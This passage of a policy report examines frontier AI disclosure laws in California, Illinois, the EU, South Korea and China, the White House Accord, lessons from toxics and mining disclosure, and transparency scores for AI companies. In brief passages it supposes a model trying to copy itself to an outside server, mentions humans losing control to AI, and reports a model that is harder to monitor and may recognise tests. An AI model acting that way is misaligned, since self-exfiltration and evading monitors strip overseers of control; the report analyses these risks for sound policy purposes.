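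The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three state laws together a de facto national standard because developers will offer their frontier models in all three states.

### Federal attempts to override the states

By early December 2026, the federal government had not displaced these laws, though it had been trying to restrict state regulation since President Trump issued an executive order for that purpose in December 2025. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every such move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress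 can override state AI laws, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their 269-page draft would also have required audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A three-year freeze starting in 2027 could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place, so its effect on safety would depend heavily on whether the federal audits were at least as good.

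The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has changed the prospects for state and federal AI laws but hasn't settled them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government's main measure so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later accounts list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

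The accord promised independent audits and protection against models gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump also planned a ten-person oversight board, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

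| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

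If the companies keep these promises, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The accord also covers Meta, which has refused to sign the EU Code. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies set the minimum standards themselves. Basu (2026) summarised part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

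State law could make some of these promises enforceable. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a large developer claimed that an auditor was checking its safeguards against biological weapons when it had hired no auditor, California could fine it. If the developer committed to an audit in its published framework, the law would require it to carry out that audit.

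### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the laws on frontier models than to ordinary product regulation. Article 32 requires companies whose AI systems exceed a training threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The article covers safety in general, which clearly includes severe harm, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Unlike SB 53, it requires companies to mitigate the risks. Companies can be fined under these duties when they ignore an order to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

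China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms for any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Officials can also require an explanation of the training data. The rules mainly concern what services tell the public, including politically forbidden content, discrimination and false information. They do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would give the authorities no warning of an accident inside a laboratory.

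### California and the EU compared

| | EU: models with systemic risk | California: large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the information? | The AI Office sees most of it; signatories of the Code publish summaries only where necessary | The public sees the framework and release report, with redactions; the state sees internal-use summaries and incident reports |
| Must the company reduce the risk? | Yes, though to no fixed level | Only as far as its own framework commits it to |
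| Do the duties cover internal use? | Partly; a Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market | Yes, through the framework and regular summaries to the state |
| What can a false statement cost? | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading replies to official requests | Up to $1 million per violation, for public statements as well |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, equal to the maximum California penalty for 600 separate violations. But California's rule covers more statements. A company that told a newspaper its model had passed biological tests it had never run would violate SB 53 immediately. The AI Act's chapter on models has no general rule for press statements, so the company would risk an EU fine only if it repeated the claim to the AI Office or broke another duty. California also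 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not normally be punished.

A developer operating in both California and the European Union may send California a summary of the dangers from its internal use of an unreleased model months before it must give the AI Office a Model Report. The AI Office can order changes to the model but may not know of the danger, and SB 53 does not let California order them. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, but it does not provide for sharing these summaries with a foreign regulator, so the AI Office would have to ask the company.

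## How could disclosure reduce the risk of a catastrophe?

A disclosure rule makes people safer only if the information reaches somebody who can respond to it and the company then changes what it does.

In *Full Disclosure*, a book mainly about American disclosure laws, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) study "targeted transparency", meaning laws that make organisations publish specific facts in order to reduce a risk or improve a service. In the "action cycle" they describe, readers such as customers, investors or neighbours change their choices in response to those facts, and the organisation notices and alters its products or practices.

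A disclosure law can succeed at the start of this cycle and still fail at the end. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. The cycle can also fail much earlier, if users don't understand the information. American employers must provide safety data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but workers in one study understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. Los Angeles, by contrast, puts a simple hygiene grade of A, B or C in restaurant windows, where diners see it as they choose where to eat. A Model Report is much more like a safety data sheet than a hygiene grade.

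*Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of the book, lists six conditions under which disclosure laws work best. Catastrophic AI risk meets two of them fairly well, because developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they can reduce the risk, for instance by delaying a release. Three more are doubtful, because experts have no agreed measure of the chance that a model will enable a pandemic, the evidence is hard to explain to non-experts, and many readers have no good way to respond to it.

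The sixth condition is that uneven results must be acceptable. The US Congress banned leaded petrol, rather than requiring labels and letting drivers choose, because it would not accept that children in some places would go on breathing more lead than children elsewhere. Catastrophic risk is an extreme case of the same problem. If nine developers respond to disclosure by becoming more careful and a tenth does not, the tenth company's model could still help someone start an epidemic that spreads beyond the company's customers.

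### When would a company hold back a release?

Suppose a company worth €100 billion can earn €2 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance that the release leads to €500 billion of harm. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of €100 billion, or €1 billion. This is less than it would earn, so it releases the model. Society's expected loss is €5 billion, which is more than the €2 billion gained.

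Now suppose the company must report the danger, and the report might trigger a response that costs it €1.5 billion, such as an order to take the model off the market for several months. If the chance of that response is *q*, the company's expected gain in billions of euros is

2 − 1 − 1.5*q*.

This falls below zero only if *q* is more than two thirds, so a response that is only slightly more likely than not would leave the decision unchanged.

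A two-thirds chance of success is hard to reach when a process has several steps. The company's tests must reveal the danger, its report must describe the danger clearly, an official must read and understand the report, and the official must then act. If each step has a 90% chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9^4, or about 66%. This is just under two thirds, so the company still releases the model.

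Several weaker pressures can together have the same effect. A 40% chance of the €1.5 billion order has an expected cost of €600 million. If there is also a 50% chance that worried customers will leave, at a cost of €1 billion, the expected cost rises to €1.1 billion and the company holds back. But both pressures depend on the same report, and they disappear if the company leaves the danger out of it.

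A fine would not be enough here. Even if the company were certain to be fined €600 million, the AI Act's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it would still come out €400 million ahead. Fines also apply only to breaches of duty, and a company that honestly reports a 1% risk has met its reporting duty. Unless the AI Office can show that the company broke its separate duty to mitigate the risk, the response has to come from someone else, such as customers, investors or the company's own board.

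Fines are more useful for keeping reports honest. *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) calls substantial penalties for false or missing reports an essential part of any successful system. The example suggests that a €600 million fine would be too small. If an honest report were certain to trigger the response, an honest company would not release the model and would earn nothing. A company that hid the danger would expect to gain €1 billion from the release, and a 50% chance of the fine would still leave it with an expected gain of €700 million.

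A company could avoid disclosing a danger without lying, by never running the test that would reveal it. A duty to disclose therefore needs a duty to test. Article 55 of the AI Act requires testing, whereas SB 53 largely lets each company choose its tests in its own framework.

### What happened in factories and mines

The best-known disclosure law is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures.

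Reported releases then fell by more than 40% nationwide, according to Bui and Helgeson (2007), in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*. But nobody had tracked these releases before the law, so there was no earlier trend to compare them with. Bui and Helgeson studied makers of printed circuit boards, whose reported releases fell by more than 96% between 1988 and 2003. They attribute part of the fall to the closure of the dirtiest plants, part to ordinary pollution law, and a significant share to disclosure. Reductions were larger in states that had set goals for cutting releases, though most of those states had no penalties for missing them. Companies there may have cut releases because they expected stricter rules if they did nothing.

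*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, is more sceptical. It attributes the fall in refineries' toxic emissions mostly to conventional limits on other pollutants. Where disclosure did help, it was most likely because state and local governments used the data.

The reported figures may also overstate how much the air improved. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the figures with government monitor readings and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the measurements. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states publicised the data, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health hardly changed. A total measured by weight counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent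 carcinogen. An AI developer could similarly improve its score on a published benchmark without making an attack any less likely.

The evidence from mining is stronger. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring companies registered with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared changes after the rule at mines owned by the 151 affected companies with changes at other mines over the same period. Violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, but labour productivity also fell by about 0.9%.

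The government had been publishing the same safety records on a website since 2000, but few people looked at it. Putting the records in front of investors seems to have made the difference. When a company announced that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings.

This is encouraging for AI disclosure, but mining differs in two important ways. First, mine injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 13% fall, but they could not detect a 13% fall in the chance of an engineered pandemic. Second, the violations were found by government inspectors, who must visit every underground mine at least four times a year, whereas a Model Report is mainly the company's own account of itself.

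Disclosure can also move a risk elsewhere. American power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year must report their emissions. The Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) describes research on companies with plants both above and below that threshold. These companies cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them by 25% to 60% at those that did not. An AI developer could respond similarly by distilling a model that stays under 10^25 operations, or by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.

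### Who would act on a report about AI?

The AI Office has the strongest powers of any reader, and the refinery study suggests that governments are often the readers who matter. But officials may not use what they receive. Li (2019), in *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities*, found that US regulators took fewer actions under the Clean Air Act against factories that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, and did not react to yearly changes in the figures. Li sees the two policies as complementary, since other readers were putting pressure on the same factories. The same pattern would be worrying for AI, because a long and competent report might lead officials to look less closely at a model when few other readers can see the evidence.

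Downstream businesses can switch providers, but they have little reason to do so because of the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The firm that built the recruitment tool Longlist on the model Heron cares whether Heron ranks nurses fairly, but it gains almost nothing by paying more for a model that is less likely to help a terrorist. A hospital that lets an AI agent into its own network has more reason to ask about loss of control, since it could be the first victim.

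A company that discloses its pollution can face pressure from neighbours as well as customers. When several industries joined the Toxics Release Inventory in 1998, median house prices in the affected areas fell by 2% to 3%, according to *Toxic Assets* (2012), although earlier research had found little effect. Toffel and Dowell, in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), doubted that the same pressure would work for greenhouse gases, whose harm is global. The harm from an engineered pandemic would also be global, so no town would have a special reason to campaign against the company whose model made it possible.

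Investors respond to some disclosures. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on news of their toxic releases later cut those releases more than others in their industry. The refinery study found no significant effect on share prices after correcting for the release of every company's figures on the same day, when other news could have moved all the shares together. Even if investors fully understood the risk, the share price would reflect only the €100 billion that the company itself could lose, not the other €400 billion. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would bear some of the rest, so it has more reason to object. Investors may also welcome news of a dangerous capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, because the same capability makes the model valuable.

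Insurance could in principle make the company face the whole risk. A fair premium against a 1% chance of €500 billion in damage would be €5 billion, which is more than the early release would earn. However, no insurer could pay a claim of that size, there are no past claims to calculate the 1% from, and a company that can lose only €100 billion would not choose to buy the cover.

Courts can use disclosures to decide how much care a company should have taken. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Radios were available and cheap, though not yet customary on tugs. If most developers' published frameworks included outside tests of biological safeguards, a company that skipped them would struggle to argue that it had been reasonably careful. The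 threat of liability should work best against moderate disasters. In the release example, the company already expects to lose everything it owns if the worst happens, so a clearer standard of care would not change its calculation.

Disclosure lets rival developers copy a good safeguard, or check their own models for a flaw that someone else has reported. They can also learn that a competitor is ahead and hurry to catch up. Competition weakens the other pressures too. If a company holds back a dangerous model and a rival takes the €2 billion by releasing an equally dangerous one, society is no safer. Disclosure might help here, but only if each company believed the others' reports that they were also holding back.

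A company's staff often know about a danger before release, when the company can still prevent it. If the company has published a framework, an engineer can quote its written promises to a manager who wants to skip a test. But the engineer may be reluctant to object if their salary and shares depend on the release.

Independent researchers can find mistakes and tell officials or journalists, though they cannot stop a model's release. Their effect depends partly on whether anyone reports what they find. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* describes a search of local newspapers for stories about the annual release of the toxics data. Of the 20 biggest polluters in each state, only 4% received any coverage. Frontier developers are much better known than most chemical plants, so they should attract more attention, but a detail on page 150 of a system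 card could still go unnoticed.

### Does writing a risk assessment help by itself?

A risk assessment might improve a company's decisions even if nobody outside the company reads it. People who have to write down how a model could cause harm may notice something they had missed, or find that a colleague disagrees.

Some evidence for this comes from the chemical industry. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their production processes and write plans for reducing toxic chemicals, without telling them what the plans should achieve. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants and found that those with planning duties cut their toxic releases more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. However, the plants reported their own releases. Factories also often save money by wasting fewer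 chemicals, whereas AI providers usually lose money by delaying a model.

The release example shows when such a duty could work. Suppose the company could also wait three months and add safeguards, which would reduce its earnings from €2 billion to €1.5 billion and the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. Its own expected loss would then be €200 million, so it would expect to gain €1.3 billion, compared with €1 billion from releasing at once. A company that had never done this calculation might release at once. If it had to write the calculation down, it would see that waiting was more profitable. Waiting would also reduce society's expected loss from €5 billion to €1 billion.

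Suppose another three months' delay would remove the remaining risk but cost the company €500 million. The delay would reduce the company's own expected losses by only €200 million, so it would release the model, even though waiting would save society €1 billion. A written assessment can inform a company about its own interests, but it does not give the company a reason to protect anyone else's.

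### Learning from near misses

Aviation and nuclear power have become safer partly by studying small failures before they turn into large ones. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Wei and Heim found that few systems are used for both learning and enforcement, since people who fear a fine are less willing to report their mistakes. The AI Office receives reports of serious incidents and can also impose fines, so providers may be reluctant to report to it.

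Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone learns from them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs.

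AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails because it has the wrong password, the company might record that its security worked, even though the next model might have the right password. Airlines can at least compare near misses with a long history of crashes to see which kinds of failure tend to kill people, but AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes, so they have to guess which near misses matter.

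A record of releases without a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose every release carried the same independent 1% chance of catastrophe. Ten releases would still have about a 90% chance of causing none. Ruling out a risk that high with 95% confidence would take about 300 safe releases, and by then the newest models would have little in common with the first.

### Details that would help attackers

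Some details about AI models could help people cause harm if published, unlike a factory's emissions figures. For example, an account of how testers got a model to explain a step in making a nerve agent might help somebody make one. Other dangerous details include the exact wording that defeats a filter, the rules for what the filter blocks, and the layout of the security around a model's parameters.

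Much of the information a reader needs is less sensitive. A company could report, for example, that its model raised novices' success at a laboratory task from 20% to 40%, and say who ran the test, without describing the task precisely enough for someone to copy it. Even this carries a risk, because an attacker can learn from it which company's model is most worth using or stealing.

In software security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and publish the details once there is a fix, often after 90 days. This can work for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can fix the flaw for every user at once. It does not work for a model whose parameters people have already downloaded. A software update also cannot withdraw a published method for making a biological virus more transmissible.

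Reporting confidentially to a regulator avoids most of the danger of publishing, but almost no one else can read the report. It also puts every developer's weaknesses in one office, which would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. A company may also be tempted to call a result too dangerous to publish when it is only embarrassing. Officials who have the unredacted report can check this, provided they have the expertise.

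### When nobody is left to learn

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after Bhopal and the mining rule after Upper Big Branch. In both cases people died, the survivors found out what had gone wrong, and legislators changed the law. Legislators could not respond this way to an existential catastrophe. If humanity died out, there would be no investigation, lawsuit, insurance claim or better law. If people survived but permanently lost control to AI systems, they might understand the mistake but be unable to correct it.

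The threat of later punishment would not increase with the size of the disaster either. If the possible harm in the release example were €50 trillion instead of €500 billion, society's expected loss would rise a hundredfold, to €500 billion. The company's expected loss would remain €1 billion, and the response to its report would still need a more than two-thirds chance of changing the company's decision. The executives would presumably die along with everyone else, so they have a personal reason for caution that the owner of a distant factory lacks. But they might still go ahead if they thought the risk was tiny, or that a rival would release a similar model anyway.

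Disclosure could reduce the risk of extinction only by revealing evidence beforehand, such as a dangerous test result, a near miss or a forecast of what the next model will do. Past survival cannot show that the risk is low, because anyone able to look back will have survived, however great the risk was. Somebody would have to act on the disclosed evidence while the model still looked harmless and the company was losing money every week. An official who delayed a release on these grounds might never find out whether the model had been dangerous.

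## What have providers disclosed so far?

Since 2023, well before the duties applied, academics and campaign groups have scored AI companies on what they publish. The scores reflect which documents exist and how detailed they are, but not whether their contents are accurate.

### Before the duties applied

The longest-running measure of disclosure is a yearly index of developers of "foundation models", a term that means much the same as general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the data, labour and computation used to build a company's flagship model, the model itself and its tests, and how people use it. One indicator, for example, is whether the company names its top five sources of licensed data. Seven companies described their own practices,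 and the researchers gathered the evidence on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big American companies try to avoid the lowest ranks but have little reason to aim for the top.

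The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall probably exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers added secretive companies such as xAI and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several indicators harder to meet. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six points.

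In 2023 every company was opaque about both its models' risks and its training data. By 2025 most published some tests of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. Training data and computation remained among the subjects companies disclosed least. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

IBM's high score is no reason to worry less about catastrophes. Most of the index covers topics such as data, energy and usage policies, and IBM earned its 95 points with Granite 3.3, a fairly small model for businesses.

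The 2025 edition of the index is still the latest. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists its 13 models, which include Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. All 13 came out before the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, so the index is a good baseline for those duties but does not show their effect.

### The training-data summaries

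Early in 2026, about six months after the duty began, researchers could find no training-data summary from any major provider. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has counted the summaries since then. On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many had since appeared. By early December, AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

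The number of summaries rose from 39 in August to 80 in December, but the share of models with a summary barely changed, from 66% of 59 models to 63% of 126. Both percentages are rough. Some of the 80 summaries cover old Microsoft models that did not need one until August 2027. The list of missing summaries includes Writer's Palmyra X5, which came out in April 2025 and so probably also has until 2027. Both lists omit Alibaba and Moonshot AI, although both companies have released prominent models.

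AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness, mainly to copyright holders and other people whose data a company may have used. Small European developers got the best grades:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
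| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found | None found |
| Granite 4.2 | IBM | None found | None found |

In August, AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it scraped, although the template requires a list of the top domains. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. AIAL concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way past the law.

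Without the domain lists, outside experts also lose a weak clue to how much virology a model has read.

AIAL's list of missing summaries included 14 Google models, six from Anthropic, and four each from IBM and OpenAI. IBM's presence is surprising given its score of 95. AIAL found summaries very hard to locate (OpenAI had put one on a general help page about the AI Act), so IBM may have published something that nobody has found. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL accepts that one summary might legally cover both if OpenAI built Sol from Luna.

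In August AIAL had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published summaries too.

Other kinds of publication add little of the missing information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models whose parameters anyone can download, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as the treatment of workers. The average score was 1.77 out of 5, and in 55% of cases the card contained no evidence.

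### What the safety frameworks promise

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 government summit on AI in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

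A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of what is missing already exists somewhere in the industry. In governance, which includes decision-making, audits and transparency, the median score was 20%, while the best commitments combined would have scored 75%. This was the widest gap in any area, and companies could adopt many of these governance commitments without new science.

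Two of the weakest areas directly concern catastrophic risk. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described planned research instead of safeguards. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, a commitment that is hard to enforce under SB 53.

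Stelling and colleagues gave marks for written commitments, regardless of their quality or whether the company kept them. They also compared a young industry with others that have had decades to learn. A score of 18% therefore means that outsiders have few commitments to hold a company to, not that the company manages risk 18% as well as an airline.

### Changes that companies did not point out

Companies can also weaken their commitments when they revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

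Eight of the revisions, which together made 392 material changes, came with such an account. The accounts contained no sign of 30% of these changes and mentioned only the general area of another 34%. A reader could properly identify the remaining changes, about a third of the total.

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research compared with 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". The new version dropped the figure and compared progress with "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI's first framework promised to keep enabling "external research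 and government access". According to Zhu, all that remains of that promise is an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this change.

Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding and settled the disputed cases without a second human coder. The models' coding differed from Zhu's mostly on whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. The study also cannot establish motives. The people who write these accounts may simply be more interested in what they have added.

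A marked-up copy would solve most of the problem, since it shows every edit. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for several revisions of its framework, but not for the largest, which included 86 material changes.

No published study seems to have checked whether every large developer had an SB 53 framework ready on time, or whether the frameworks cover all ten required topics. Anthropic announced its framework before the law took effect in January 2026. Zhu reports that Anthropic has since revised it and withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can see the list of changes but cannot check it against the old text.

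xAI published no account of any kind for its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If xAI counts as a large developer, SB 53 required it to justify any material change publicly. Zhu does not accuse the company of a breach, and the law, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, does not define a "material modification".

### The system cards of autumn 2026

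Companies publish their most detailed evidence about dangerous capabilities in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The card covers the model's capabilities and safety, how well its behaviour matches what Anthropic intended, and the model's possible welfare.

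OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, reports that the model's "monitorability" has decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that people and software watching it are less able to detect misbehaviour. The company says it has added monitoring whenever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools, at significant cost. It also discusses how far it can trust its tests if the model recognises that it is being tested. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's shorter overview. However, Astra might have received fewer flags because it is harder to monitor.

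Much of this goes beyond what the law entitles the public to see:

| Content of the cards | Does the law require companies to publish it? |
|---|---|
| Release date, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Yes, under SB 53 |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role | Yes, under SB 53, for large developers |
| Methods and detailed results of individual tests | No; signatories of the EU Code give these to the AI Office |
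| Reduced monitorability and flags for misbehaviour | Probably only as far as they affect the assessment of catastrophic risk |
| Scores for coding and office work | No |
| The model's possible welfare | No |

The AI Act requires none of this to be public, and the Code requires published summaries only where they are necessary. A large developer could probably meet SB 53 with a few pages, so most of a 200-page card is voluntary. The developer could shorten its next card without breaking either law, unless it has promised the detail in its own framework.

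The cards also leave out much of what the Model Documentation Form collects. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the previous versions of Fable and Mythos, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The public can therefore read a good deal about what such a model does in tests, which is the more useful information for assessing catastrophic risk, but very little about how the company made it.

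Providers have sometimes published model or system cards late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. A similar delay could now breach SB 53, at least for the largest models.

### Has the law increased disclosure?

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with risks from advanced AI, graded companies shortly before SB 53 took effect and again six months after. Seven experts graded nine companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

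Two of the six areas most directly concern disclosure. The December grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Information sharing, Dec 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Safety framework, Dec 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B | B- | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C+ | C |
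| Meta | D- | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | C- | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D | F | D- |
| xAI | C | D | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | D- | Not graded | F |

The eight companies in both editions averaged 2.0 for information sharing in December and 1.7 in July, on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1. Their average for safety frameworks rose from 1.3 to 1.4.

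The fall in information-sharing grades is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. The experts choose how to weight the ten indicators, which include a company's policy positions on AI safety laws and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence. A company's grade could therefore fall because of its lobbying, even if it published as much as before.

Zhu's figures do not show an improvement either. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. The standard error of that difference would be about five percentage points if every change were independent, and it is probably larger because changes in the same revision are not. The data are consistent with a small improvement, no effect or a deterioration.

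The training-data summaries are the best evidence that a duty worked. They follow an EU template, and it is hard to think of another reason for so many companies to fill it in during the same year. By contrast, Anthropic did not publish the size and architecture of its models, which no law required it to disclose. The timing of the summaries suggests that companies responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty, which had already applied for a year. If so, whether the grades improve may depend on whether the Commission is willing to fine a provider for a vague summary.

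But the summary is among the documents with the least information about catastrophic risk. System cards contain far more, and leading companies were publishing long ones before either law applied. A card in 2026 could be longer because of SB 53, because customers wanted more detail, or because the model has more dangerous abilities to describe.

Voluntary reporting can also raise these scores substantially. When the transparency index asked companies for reports in 2024, the average score rose by 21 points in seven months, without any legal duty to disclose. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

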